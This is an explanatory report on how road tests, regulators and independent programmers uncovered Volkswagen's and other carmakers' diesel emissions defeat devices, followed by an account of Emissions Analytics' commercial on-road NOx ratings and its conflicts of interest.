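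### What came out of the tailpipe

The table shows the average NOx emissions, in grams per kilometre, that Thompson and colleagues measured on each route. The figure in brackets is that average divided by the limit of 0.043. For example, the Jetta averaged 1.505 on the mountain route, which is 35 times the limit.

| Route | Jetta (NOx trap) | Passat (urea) | BMW X5 (urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14 times) | 0.344 (8 times) | 0.048 (1.1 times) |
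| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23 times) | 0.809 (19 times) | 0.070 (1.6 times) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35 times) | 0.671 (16 times) | 0.409 (9.5 times) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34 times) | 0.675 (16 times) | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 (19 times) | 0.053 (1.2 times) |

The comparison favored the cars. Thompson and colleagues used the limit that a car must still meet after ten years or 120,000 miles, although American rules also set a tighter limit for the first 50,000 miles. Starting with a warm engine also helped, because a urea catalyst removes little NOx until it heats up. On the FTP-75, the Passat's NOx emissions fell by 92 percent between the cold first phase and the warm second phase.

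Both Volkswagens passed on the rollers in CARB's laboratory. Over the FTP-75 test cycle, including the cold start, the Jetta averaged 0.022 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in two tests, about half the limit, and the Passat averaged 0.016 in three, a little over a third of the limit. On the Los Angeles streets that the cycle is based on, the Jetta emitted about 45 times as much as it had in the laboratory, and the Passat about 50 times as much.

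Hard driving is a poor explanation for the difference. The US06 test cycle has much the same mix of speeds as the highway route, but harsher acceleration. On that cycle, the Passat emitted about 97 percent less than the limit and the Jetta about 58 percent more, when neither car was cleaning its soot filter. On the highway, the Passat emitted eight times the limit and the Jetta 14 times.

On the long trip to Seattle, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, six times the limit, and emitted about twice as much in and around cities as on the highway. But it met the limit on flat stretches of California's San Joaquin Valley, where it cruised at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. The catalyst could evidently work outside the laboratory, at least in easy conditions.

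Press reports and the ICCT usually say that the Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. That range comes from the rounded figures in the study's summary, which gives 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 for the Passat. The two cars' route averages ranged from 8 to 35 times the limit. The BMW's averages were slightly over the limit on all three routes other than the mountain road, although the summary describes the car as at or below the limit on those routes.

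### Why the result was hard to dismiss

The researchers did not believe the numbers at first. The team had expected the Passat to be the cleanest of the three cars, according to Autoblog's *Researcher how VW got caught* (2015). German told LSA Magazine (2016) that he thought the car was malfunctioning, while the engineers blamed their equipment and kept recalibrating it, but got the same results each time.

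The laboratory tests made a fault in the cars unlikely. A broken trap or worn-out catalyst would have let NOx through in the laboratory too, but the Volkswagens had easily passed the FTP-75 there. A badly running engine would probably have raised other pollutants too, but carbon monoxide was far below its limit on every route. Hydrocarbons exceeded their limit only in the Jetta, by at most about a quarter.

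The BMW's results made it hard to blame the Volkswagens' emissions on diesel technology in general. The BMW used the same kind of NOx control as the Passat and drove four of the same routes. It also carried much more extra weight than the Volkswagens, so the weight of the instruments can't explain their emissions. Without the BMW, Volkswagen could have argued, with support from Europe's experience, that no diesel could meet such a strict limit in real traffic.

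The comparison with the BMW has weaknesses. CARB did not test the BMW on the rollers, and the car drove the highway route only once. Its city test in Los Angeles fell on a public holiday, when light traffic let it average 38 kilometres an hour, compared with 24 for the Volkswagens, and this probably lowered its emissions. But its emissions were even lower in San Francisco, the city route with the steepest streets and the hardest acceleration, where the Passat emitted about 15 times as much as the BMW.

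The BMW did poorly on the mountain road, but German said that spikes in NOx were not uncommon when a diesel drove uphill. He could not explain why the Volkswagens had such high emissions in normal driving.

The most likely cause was the way Volkswagen had designed or programmed its emission controls, since the cars were in working order, the instruments were accurate and the technology was proven. The engineers could not investigate further because they had no access to the software. Combining road and laboratory tests still narrowed the possible causes much more than either could have alone. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes how the university later used the same combination on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles.

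### Innocent explanations

Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons why the Passat did so much worse than the BMW. The two cars might use different types of catalyst or control them differently, or the Passat's catalyst might be too small. Volkswagen might also have chosen to inject less urea so that owners could go longer between refills. All of these would be design decisions, and the report did not call any of them illegal.

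The engineers had a more detailed theory for the Jetta. A diesel's soot filter has to burn itself clean from time to time, which can take up to 15 minutes. During the burn, the engine cannot produce the fuel-rich exhaust that empties the NOx trap, so the trap fills up and NOx starts to escape. On three routes, the Jetta cleaned its filter during only one of the two runs, and that run produced 19 to 97 percent more NOx. The largest increase also coincided with rush-hour traffic.

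The theory explains why the Jetta's results varied, but not most of the excess. In runs without filter cleaning, the Jetta still emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on the highway, 1.38 on the mountain road and 1.24 in San Diego, or roughly 10, 32 and 29 times the limit. Marc Besch, then a graduate student on the team, also looked for an answer in a two-part paper that Volkswagen's engineers had published about the engine in 2008. He still could not account for the full extent of the emissions, according to Lawrence, Elgin and Silver's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* (2015).

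The researchers also limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, which differed from one another in maker or NOx control. One Jetta cannot show how all Jettas behave, but a defect in that car alone is an unlikely explanation, because a Passat with the same engine and a different NOx control had the same problem.

The report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and accused nobody. Vehicle A was still easy to identify, because the report's explanation of its trap cites the 2008 paper, which has Volkswagen's name in its title. But it was sensible not to make an accusation. German said that one could not accuse companies of such a thing without being absolutely sure.

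He also did not believe another manufacturer would take the same risk after the $1 billion settlement over truck engines. Even the engineers who had worked on the truck cases did not connect them with the new results, and Thiruvengadam said the news about Volkswagen in 2015 shocked them as much as anyone. Like the European officials before them, they had measured the effect of a defeat device without recognising it.

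### The presentation in San Diego

The team presented its results at the end of March 2014 at the Real World Emissions Workshop in San Diego, which Lawrence and colleagues call the field's most important conference. The team did not name the cars, but specialists could work out from the engine and the NOx trap that one was a Volkswagen.

Jens Borken-Kleefeld, an emissions researcher from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, was in the audience. He had come to learn why diesels seemed cleaner in the United States, which was also why the ICCT had commissioned the study. He realised that American diesels had the same technology as European ones and performed just as badly. The Americans in the room seemed to miss the significance, he said, and when he approached some US regulators, "They shrugged their shoulders." This is one man's recollection from after the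 scandal, when the significance was obvious, but it fits the earlier reaction in Europe.

Someone from Volkswagen contacted the team for more details, and early in 2015 engineers from the company's test centre in Oxnard, California, called to ask about the routes. Carder tried to interest Volkswagen in a follow-up study with more cars, without success.

None of this seemed suspicious to the team. Carmakers often learned of emissions problems from researchers and quietly fixed them. Carder assumed Volkswagen had recalled the cars, and he was so confident that he did not ask his contacts at CARB.

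The university might have left the matter there, because its job was to measure emissions for a client and it had delivered its final report on 15 May 2014. The ICCT had more reason to pursue the result, because it existed to help regulators. That month it sent the findings to CARB, the EPA and Volkswagen.

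## How regulators and independent programmers proved that Volkswagen's software cheated

The EPA formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's final report. During those months CARB, working with the EPA, forced Volkswagen to explain the gap between its cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road, which neither the university nor the ICCT had the power to do. After the company confessed, programmers with no official role read the code in its cars' engine computers and showed how the software recognised a test.

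The West Virginia engineers never claimed to have done either. Arvind Thiruvengadam's slides, *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, state that the team "did not find any defeat devices" and that CARB "carried the torch".

### What Volkswagen told the regulators

The statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea to the Justice Department is the fullest record of the company's side. Volkswagen agreed that the statement was true, so it carries more weight than a prosecutor's allegations. However, it binds only the company and identifies the managers by letter, not by name.

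Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014, and engineers set up a task force to answer the regulators' questions. On 28 April its members told a manager how much Volkswagen might be fined per car if regulators found the device. Oliver Schmidt, who oversaw environmental compliance in the United States, wrote in an e-mail that Thiruvengadam quotes, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." If not, he added, everything would stay as it was. The managers decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

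CARB asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran its own tests. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees gave it several false reasons for the gap, including driving patterns and technical problems. Scientists in Europe and West Virginia had suggested similar reasons in good faith, which probably made Volkswagen's harder to reject. Volkswagen also offered to fix the cars, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update their software.

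An update from around that time made the cheating more precise. In 2012 parts had begun to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and running the emission controls at full strength for longer than the exhaust system could withstand.

To fix this, the engineers had the car start in its road mode and switch to the cleaner mode only when the software detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they added a check for steering wheel movement, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. A senior manager approved the check in April 2013, while the West Virginia team was driving around California. Volkswagen installed the check in new cars and later in customers' cars during maintenance, and employees told regulators and owners that the update was an improvement.

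### A test the software did not know

CARB let the recall go ahead but warned Volkswagen that it would check the results. It began testing in May 2015 with an updated car from the 2012 model year, according to its 18 September letter to the company. The car failed the NOx standard on some of the official cycles. When CARB measured it on the road with a PEMS, it emitted less NOx than before but still much more than it should have.

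Volkswagen could still blame a road result on traffic, hills or weather, so CARB went back to the laboratory dynamometer, where those explanations would not apply. It created a cycle that repeated the second phase of the FTP-75 over and over. The speeds came from an official test, but the full sequence matched none. The car injected too little urea, and its NOx emissions kept rising even though the catalyst was hot enough to work.

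CARB gave Volkswagen these results on 8 July 2015. It was also investigating why the cars' built-in diagnostics, which should report a failing emission control, had not detected a fault.

An outside laboratory with a dynamometer could have run the same cycle and obtained stronger evidence than a road test provides, but Volkswagen could have offered another technical excuse or ignored the laboratory.

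### The threat to the 2016 models

American carmakers need a new certificate for every model year. Each application must list every auxiliary emission control device, the legal term for anything that adjusts the emission controls to the conditions. It must also state the conditions each device senses and the reason for it. Such devices can be legal, and ICCT (2016) found that the American and European rules exempt almost the same ones. But the two systems differ in what carmakers must disclose and in how they penalise a carmaker that leaves a device out.

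The regulators could therefore demand an explanation without first proving that Volkswagen had cheated, and they could use the certification deadline to enforce the demand. They threatened not to certify the company's 2016 diesels, which it could not sell without a certificate. The threat led managers in Germany to ask for a briefing, which they received on 27 July.

Even then the company at first continued to hide the defeat device. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, and did not disclose it. On 18 August managers approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting the next day. But at that meeting, in El Monte, one employee disobeyed and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September a manager formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that the device existed, but gave the false impression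 that he had only just learned of it.

The first disclosure thus depended partly on one person's decision to ignore instructions. Without that decision, Volkswagen might have taken longer to admit the cheating, but it would have had no 2016 diesels to sell in the United States in the meantime.

Between the two meetings, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as advice to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

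According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the EPA's notice of 18 September described software that sensed the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

### Audi's false assurance

CARB's experience with a larger engine shows that asking a manufacturer about a problem achieves little if nobody checks the answer. In January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen it would not approve 2016 models with the 3.0-litre diesel until Audi, which had developed the engine, confirmed that these cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

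The assurance was false. The 3.0-litre cars injected less urea on the road than in a test. Using less urea let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let owners drive further between services.

New tests exposed the second device. A week after the first violation notice, EPA (2015) told all carmakers to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars. CARB (2015) then reported that it had used its new screening method on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. On 2 November, the EPA issued a second notice, covering the 3.0-litre cars.

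Volkswagen said the same day that no software in these engines altered emissions "in a forbidden manner". On 19 November Audi admitted to three undisclosed devices. When the EPA pressed its representatives, they conceded that one met the definition of a defeat device.

### Fines and prison sentences

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The department estimated that about 590,000 cars were involved. An earlier settlement over the 2.0-litre cars had cost up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners. German prosecutors fined the company one billion euros in 2018. IAV, a German engineering firm, paid $35 million for its part in the conspiracy. Prosecutors accepted in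 IAV's *Plea Agreement* that the firm could not afford more.

In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

Unlike the earlier settlement over truck engines, this one brought the West Virginia centre no money, according to Thiruvengadam.

### An engine computer from eBay

By autumn 2015 the public knew that Volkswagen's software cheated, but few of the details. Felix Domke, a programmer who owned a Volkswagen Sharan, wanted to see for himself. He described his method in a blog post, *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), and his results in *The exhaust emissions scandal Dieselgate*, a talk he gave with Daniel Lange at a hackers' congress that December.

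Without asking Volkswagen for anything, Domke bought a similar engine computer, taken from a Passat, on eBay for about 150 euros. He got around a lock on the chip that was meant to stop people from copying its program. He also plugged a laptop into the diagnostic socket of his own car and read about 50 of the computer's internal values per second while the engine ran.

The program was about two megabytes of machine code with no readable text. To make sense of it, Domke used a file that lists the names and memory addresses of the program's variables, often with short descriptions in German. Carmakers use such files to adjust engines, and copies circulate among enthusiasts who modify their cars.

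The Sharan uses urea to remove NOx, and its computer had two ways of calculating the dose. The main one modelled the catalyst in detail. A simpler one kept the dose low to prevent ammonia from escaping, which was a reasonable fallback for conditions in which the detailed model was unreliable. But one of the conditions for switching to the simpler method was that a temperature be above a value lower than absolute zero. That is always true, so engine protection can't explain the threshold.

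The car therefore used the low dose by default. It consumed 0.6 litres of urea per 1,000 kilometres, when Domke expected about 2.5. Apart from some workshop functions, the software used the detailed model only if the engine was warm enough, the air pressure was in the right range, and the distance driven since starting stayed between upper and lower limits that changed as the drive went on. Domke plotted these limits together with the distance a car covers in the NEDC, the official test cycle, and found that the cycle stayed between them.

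He then tested this on a dynamometer. While he followed the NEDC, the car injected plenty of urea. When he drove fast enough to cross the upper limit, the injection stopped immediately, although the detailed model's calculations still showed that more was needed.

Some critics objected that Domke's list of variables belonged to a slightly different version of the program. He replied that he had matched the two versions piece by piece. The dynamometer run is better evidence against the objection, because the car behaved as his reading of the code predicted.

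He acknowledged that his car injected some urea in ordinary driving, and that he could not say how much less this was than in a test or whether other models worked the same way. He had studied one car, three months after Volkswagen's admission, and he knew what kind of thing to look for.

### Nine hundred versions of the program

Domke then joined computer scientists from Bochum and San Diego to find out how widespread the software was. Their paper, *How They Did It* (Contag, Li et al., 2017), examined 926 firmware images, which are copies of the complete program in an engine computer. Most of the recent images came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and others came from car tuners. Tuners' websites also supplied technical documents by Bosch, which made the computers. The researchers could not be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked key parts against the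 code.

Bosch wrote the program, and each carmaker adapted it by setting thousands of values. The test recognition was in a function called the "acoustic condition", a name that apparently dates from its first use in altering how the engine injected fuel. In most versions it worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way, provided that temperatures and air pressure were within very broad limits.
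2. It then tracked the time and the distance driven, and compared them with as many as seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at that moment in a particular test.
3. If the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to different settings for the engine and the emission controls.

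This design erred toward keeping emissions low. A car might run clean on the road for longer than necessary, but it would rarely turn dirty during a test. This bias explains why parts broke in 2012. It may also explain why CARB's homemade test cycle worked, since repeating one slow phase changes how far the car has travelled at each moment.

A cruder device can work on the same principle. In the early 1990s General Motors built Cadillacs that changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests at the time took place with it off.

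Contag and colleagues wrote a tool called CurveDiff to search hundreds of programs. It looked for places where a program read values from two curves for the same moment and then checked whether a third number lay between them. It compared these curves with the published test cycles. Using the tool was at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on a dynamometer, and it did not depend on Bosch's naming.

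CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 images. The proportion of Volkswagens that cheated may be different, because the researchers took whatever images they could get, including many versions for the same models. A program can also contain the curves without using them, and some of the images had the function switched off. The researchers therefore checked whether the result of the test recognition could alter how much exhaust the engine recirculated. It could in 268 images, and in 247 of those the settings for test and road differed.

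Recirculating less exhaust reduces wear on the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles, although the law required 120,000.

The images also show how the device developed. Five pairs of curves first appeared in a version from May 2007, and by 2009 there were seven. Four Passat images, all dated 3 December 2014, added the steering-wheel check. They also matched more test cycles than any other images did, including versions of the WLTP, which Europe had not yet adopted. The more test cycles a program can match, the more often ordinary driving will resemble one, and the steering-wheel check would help rule out those false matches. CARB was already investigating, and Volkswagen announced its recall that month.

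### Finding a device that nobody had admitted

Domke and his colleagues had so far explained a fraud that Volkswagen had already admitted. The Fiat 500X, a small diesel SUV, was a harder case. Tests had shown high emissions, but Fiat Chrysler said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

Contag and colleagues bought a copy of the car's program from a tuning website and found a timer in it, but no curves. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test, the program emptied the NOx trap less often. Bosch's document labelled the two sets of rules "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving".

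Fiat Chrysler's statement may have been literally accurate on that point, since a timer does not detect a test, but the labels make it hard to believe the timer had an innocent purpose. CurveDiff would have missed the timer because it searched only for curves. The researchers found it by hand, after road and laboratory tests had already raised suspicions about the car.

Outsiders could therefore detect a gap and, with enough skill, find its cause without a regulator's help. They might have done so for Volkswagen years earlier, since the curves were in its cars from the start of American sales in 2008 and used engine computers were cheap. Nobody looked because hardly anyone suspected software. The work also depended on files that Bosch and the carmakers had never meant to publish, and a manufacturer with better security could have prevented much of it.

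Testers can also catch cheating software without seeing its code. CARB caught Volkswagen's on a dynamometer by changing the test cycle. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," which is true of the published cycles. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) turned CARB's approach into a seven-step method that governments and outside testers can use, and tried it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

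Neither route let outsiders take the remaining step of compelling an explanation. Fiat Chrysler had still not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their paper. Code can show what a program does, but a criminal investigation brought out the internal e-mails and accounts of meetings that showed who at Volkswagen had approved the software and why.

Domke later examined the software of dozens of engine computers, and Karsten Burger, a court-appointed expert, worked on documenting such programs for judges. In their joint talk, *10 years of Dieselgate*, they reported that courts usually ruled that the suspicious logic Domke found was a defeat device.

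## Emissions Analytics: a company that sells on-road test data

By the time the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, a British company called Emissions Analytics had measured the exhaust of more than 1,000 cars on public roads, compared with the three cars that West Virginia University had tested. The company's tests included over 200 European diesels, which on average emitted about four times the legal limit for NOx. The company published averages like this in its newsletter but sold most of the results for individual cars, and carmakers were among its customers.

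### Who buys the data

Nick Molden founded Emissions Analytics in 2011 to find out how much fuel cars used in ordinary driving. He and his chairman, Eric Verdon Roe, had close links with the motoring press, where journalists had noticed cars falling further short of their official fuel economy. "There was a bit of rip-off Britain about it," Molden told Lofthouse in *The Topsy-Turvy World of Air Quality* (2018). Two magazines, What Car? in Britain and Motor Trend in the United States, published the company's fuel figures.

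A PEMS calculates fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust and can record NOx on the same drive, so the company built up pollution data on cars it was testing for fuel economy.

Unlike IIHS and the ICCT, Emissions Analytics has to earn its money from customers, by selling subscriptions to its database and running tests they commission. Molden (2016), in *The role of in-use PEMS testing to ensure regulatory compliance*, listed carmakers, parts suppliers, fuel and chemical companies, regulators, consultancies and the consumer press among those the company worked with. The makers of most cars sold in Europe used its data, according to edie, a sustainability news site. In 2021 the company did research for Leigh Day (2021), a law firm that represents drivers in claims against carmakers.

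### The road test

Every car follows a fixed route on public roads. Molden's *Electric vehicles now rated by EQUA Index* describes the route as equal parts town, country and motorway driving. The test equipment adds about 100 kilograms to the car's weight. It records pollutants, the car's speed and position, the weather, and readings from the engine's computer.

Technicians warm up the engine and close the windows before each run, BusinessCar reported. They also repeat parts of the route, driving both aggressively and gently, to see how much the driver affects the result. The cars have been driven 1,000 to 5,000 miles, according to Auto Express' *Independent tests reveal best and worst diesel cars*.

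The company tests vans on the same route both empty and fully loaded, because the official test runs them empty. In *Cargo weighs heavily for some LCVs*, Molden reported in late 2015 that Euro 5 vans emitted 5.9 times the NOx limit when empty and 12.2 times when full. The increase varied greatly between makes. Volkswagen's van emitted more than three times as much NOx when full as when empty, while emissions from Ford's van hardly changed.

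Using one route for all cars makes them easier to compare, but two PEMS tests of the same car can still differ by up to 30 percent. This difference matters mainly for cars with emissions close to the limit.

The launch announcement for the company's ratings did not identify who supplied the cars. If a carmaker lent a specially prepared car, the preparation would have improved the result, so this omission casts more doubt on the good ratings than on the bad ones.

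### The first NOx ratings

In April 2016 Emissions Analytics launched the EQUA Air Quality Index, a free website that graded about 440 models from A to H for NOx emissions. The scale is the same for every fuel and mostly follows Europe's successive diesel limits. An A means at most 0.080 grams per kilometre, the Euro 6 diesel limit.

The table shows how 62 Euro 6 diesels did, according to Motoring Research's *New EQUA ‘NCAP for NOx emissions’ test ranks real-world car pollution*.

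| Grade | NOx on the road | Euro 6 diesels in April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the Euro 6 limit | 7 |
| B | Somewhat above the Euro 6 limit | 3 |
| C | Within the older Euro 5 limit | 9 |
| D | Within the Euro 4 limit | 13 |
| E | Within the Euro 3 limit | 20 |
| F | Above the Euro 3 limit | 5 |
| G | Further above the Euro 3 limit | 2 |
| H | At least 12 times the Euro 6 limit | 3 |

On the road, 55 of the 62 cars (89 percent) exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Nearly half exceeded even the Euro 4 limit, which was two standards older. The Euro 5 diesels did worse. None earned an A or a B, and more than 50 got an H. By contrast, 41 of 45 Euro 6 petrol cars earned an A.

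Six of the seven clean diesels came from the Volkswagen group, and the other was a BMW 3 Series. The worst three were the Fiat 500X, the SsangYong Korando and a 2013 Audi A8 that was no longer on sale. Audi belongs to Volkswagen, and a Euro 5 Volkswagen Passat also got an H, so the group's good results did not extend to its older cars.

Some carmakers questioned the results, according to Honest John's *Emissions Analytics Shows Volkswagen's Latest Diesels to be Lowest in Europe*. But official tests from the same month broadly support them. The British government tested 37 types of diesel after the Volkswagen scandal, and none met its laboratory NOx limit on the road, according to Air Quality News' *All top diesel cars break real-world emission limits, tests find*.

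Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* describes a study of 39 Euro 6 diesels, which emitted between one and 22 times the limit. The study is weaker confirmation because it used Emissions Analytics' own measurements.

The ratings were useful to buyers because emissions varied widely between models. *The EQUA Index and use of PEMS for optimal market information* (Molden, 2018) reports that the cleanest tenth of diesels emitted 70 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, compared with 129 for the dirtiest tenth of petrol cars. Someone who chose a petrol car to avoid NOx could therefore buy one that emitted more of it than some diesels. The average Euro 6 diesel still emitted 382 milligrams per kilometre, nearly five times the limit.

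### The 39 percent figure

The company's headline figure for carbon dioxide is easy to misread. In October 2016 it announced that Euro 6 cars emitted an average of 181 grams per kilometre on the road, which was 39 percent above the European target of 130, according to Auto Industry Newsletter's *Car makers miss carbon dioxide target by 39%* (2016).

The figure compares road emissions with the legal target for each manufacturer's fleet-average laboratory results, not with the cars' own official results. The headline was misleading because a carmaker could legally meet the target while its cars emitted far more on the road.

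Emissions Analytics nevertheless found that cars' real-world fuel economy was on average 16 percent below the official figure in 2012, and by April 2015 the shortfall had grown to 24 percent. At that shortfall, a car burns almost a third more fuel per mile than the official figure implies and emits almost a third more carbon dioxide, which is the excess Molden gave in September 2015.

### What the company had published before the scandal

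Emissions Analytics was writing about NOx at least a year and a half before the EPA accused Volkswagen. Its newsletter *NOx in the News* (February 2014) described a study with Imperial College London in which most Euro 5 diesels emitted about three times the limit. Later that year the company gave the ICCT data for the study in which Franco and colleagues pooled road tests of fifteen diesels.

When the ICCT study came out, the company named two cars, a Mercedes C200 and a Citroën C4 Cactus, both at about three times the limit. But it said it could not release the full data for all the tests, according to Auto Express' *Diesel car pollution is 25 times over legal limit*.

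Early in 2015 Emissions Analytics was reassuring about diesel cars. The first Euro 6 diesels had averaged seven times the limit, but the company said many recent ones were down to about 2.5 times, and it objected to the "demonisation of diesel". In its newsletter it agreed with the British carmakers' trade association on this point.

The company later published data showing that this optimism was premature. By that summer it put the average for all the Euro 6 diesels it had tested at 0.340 grams per kilometre, more than four times the limit. In March 2016 Molden showed that the average for recently tested Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels fell to 2.7 times the limit in 2014 but had since risen to 3.5 times.

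European officials already knew that diesels polluted heavily on the road, so they learned little from another average emissions figure. Emissions Analytics could add a comparison of hundreds of cars by make and model, and it sold that detailed data.

The names reached a wider public only after the Volkswagen scandal. In October 2015 the Guardian obtained Emissions Analytics' averages for Mercedes-Benz, Honda, Mazda and Mitsubishi, which ranged from 0.274 to 0.484 grams per kilometre. *Four More Carmakers Join Diesel Emissions Row* (Carrington, 2015) reported that only five of about 200 diesels had matched their laboratory results. The carmakers did not dispute the numbers in their replies. Honda and Mazda said they followed the law, and Mitsubishi said the official test was never meant to represent real driving.

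Molden blamed the lenient test too. He told the Guardian that Europe had a problem of "widespread legal over-emissions". He later told Lofthouse that the Volkswagen affair had surprised him, as it had surprised the West Virginia engineers.

His company was also poorly placed to find the cause. It specialised in road tests, so it compared its results with the official figures instead of testing the same car in a laboratory, as the university had done. The Fiat 500X, for example, got an H in April 2016, but it took programmers who could read the car's code to find its timer.

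### Whether officials acted on it

Volkswagen's confession prompted far more official action than Emissions Analytics' data did. The British government, for instance, ran its tests as part of an inquiry it began because of the scandal.

In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose devices that affected emissions, and the British transport department was also investigating the company. Emissions Analytics had found that Fiat's 500X emitted 14 times the NOx limit and its Doblo van 17.8 times. Emissions Analytics' *New EQUA Index reveals true pollutant emissions for car buyers* quotes Molden as saying, "You have to be suspicious about the technology." There is no sign that his results prompted either investigation, though they supported the suspicions about Fiat's diesels.

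The clearest official use of the ratings was in London, where the mayor, Sadiq Khan, launched the Cleaner Vehicle Checker in October 2017. The website used EQUA grades to help people choose a car. The checker introduced an A+ grade for cars that emitted no more than 0.060 grams of NOx per kilometre. At the launch, 105 Euro 6 petrol cars and 11 diesel engines qualified. The checker was advisory and did not restrict which cars could be driven.

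In March 2018 Molden proposed that governments restrict diesels rated E or worse, which would have affected about half of Euro 6 diesels and most older ones. This would have targeted dirty cars more accurately than a ban on all diesels, but it would also have given legal force to ratings owned by a private company that sold data about them.

### Selling to the firms it rates

Molden told Lofthouse that his company was "in the pocket of no one" because it sold to everyone who wanted its data. Having many customers makes it less dependent on any one of them. But carmakers can use detailed comparisons with their rivals, and Molden's 2016 slides offered them "deep-dive analysis" and ratings to use in marketing. A tester that sells to carmakers has a reason not to offend them as a group, much as an AI evaluator might if developers paid for its work.

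There is some evidence that the company withheld information. In a newsletter on emission controls that weaken in cool weather, Molden reported that Euro 5 cars from seven manufacturers had clearly higher NOx emissions below 18 °C. The European Parliament's inquiry found this kind of pattern hard to explain as engine protection. But Molden wrote that he did not intend "to name names".

A wish to protect customers might explain this, but so might the need to keep some detailed results to sell. The measurements show little sign of favouritism. The 2016 index gave an H to popular Euro 5 diesels from BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Renault and Vauxhall, although most large carmakers used the company's data. Volkswagen did well with its new engines and badly with some of its old ones. The conflict of interest therefore seems to have affected what the company published more than what it measured.

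The company's first answer to the conflict was to pay for the EQUA tests itself. Emissions Analytics' *New vehicle NOx rating scheme to clear air quality confusion* describes the scheme as "owned, funded and operated by Emissions Analytics", so a carmaker can't buy a rating for a particular model. But carmakers are among the company's customers, so they still help to fund the scheme indirectly.

Publishing the grades for free is a stronger safeguard. Anyone can look up a car's grade and compare it with other tests, so the company would risk exposure if it inflated the grade of a customer's car. But the detailed results are behind a paywall, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how the company arrived at the grade.

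Emissions Analytics also set up a committee of five experts to review the test and the ratings. One was John German of the ICCT, who had helped to commission the West Virginia study. The others came from King's College London, Cambridge and Imperial College London, which was also the company's research partner. The members had reputations to protect, but their role was to advise, and the company kept all rights to the results.

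### A separate nonprofit and a published method

In 2017 the company began supporting Allow Independent Road-testing (AIR), a nonprofit that campaigned for independent tests and labels. Molden described AIR as separate from Emissions Analytics, but he had founded it with Massimo Fedeli, according to Envirotech Online's *CWA 17379 and the Future of On-Road Emissions Testing*.

Emissions Analytics and AIR continued to work closely together. Emissions Analytics' *AIR welcomes the publication of a standardised method* reports that the company carried out tests to validate a method for AIR. AIR also commissioned Imperial College to compare the EQUA test with the EU's new on-road test, and the researchers found them about equally demanding. The same person founded both organisations, so even if they are legally separate, that does little to resolve a conflict of interest.

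The published test method is more useful. In November 2017 Emissions Analytics took its procedure to the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), which brings interested parties together to agree on technical documents. The result was CWA 17379, *General guideline on real drive test methodology for compiling comparable emission data* (2019), which describes how different test centres can measure NOx in urban driving so that their results are comparable. The document is voluntary and carries less weight than a full European standard. CEN confirmed it in June 2023.

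A public method lets a rival laboratory, a regulator or a carmaker repeat a test and challenge the result. People then have less need to trust the company or to know who its customers are. The benefit depends on someone repeating the tests, which requires expensive equipment and a reason to pay for it.

### Cabin air, tyres and a Volkswagen executive

Emissions Analytics still tests exhaust, but it has expanded to cover cabin air and pollution from brakes and tyres (Emissions Analytics, *About us*). Molden (2019), in *EQUA Index*, proposed rating the air inside cars from A to H, based on how many particles get in and how much carbon dioxide builds up. In the worst cars, carbon dioxide more than trebled in a test of about half an hour with the ventilation set to recirculate air.

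AIR now publishes a Cabin AIR Index under a second CEN agreement, CWA 17934. Emissions Analytics says the agreement requires at least three tests and a car that does not come from the manufacturer. Neither safeguard appeared in the launch announcement for the NOx ratings.

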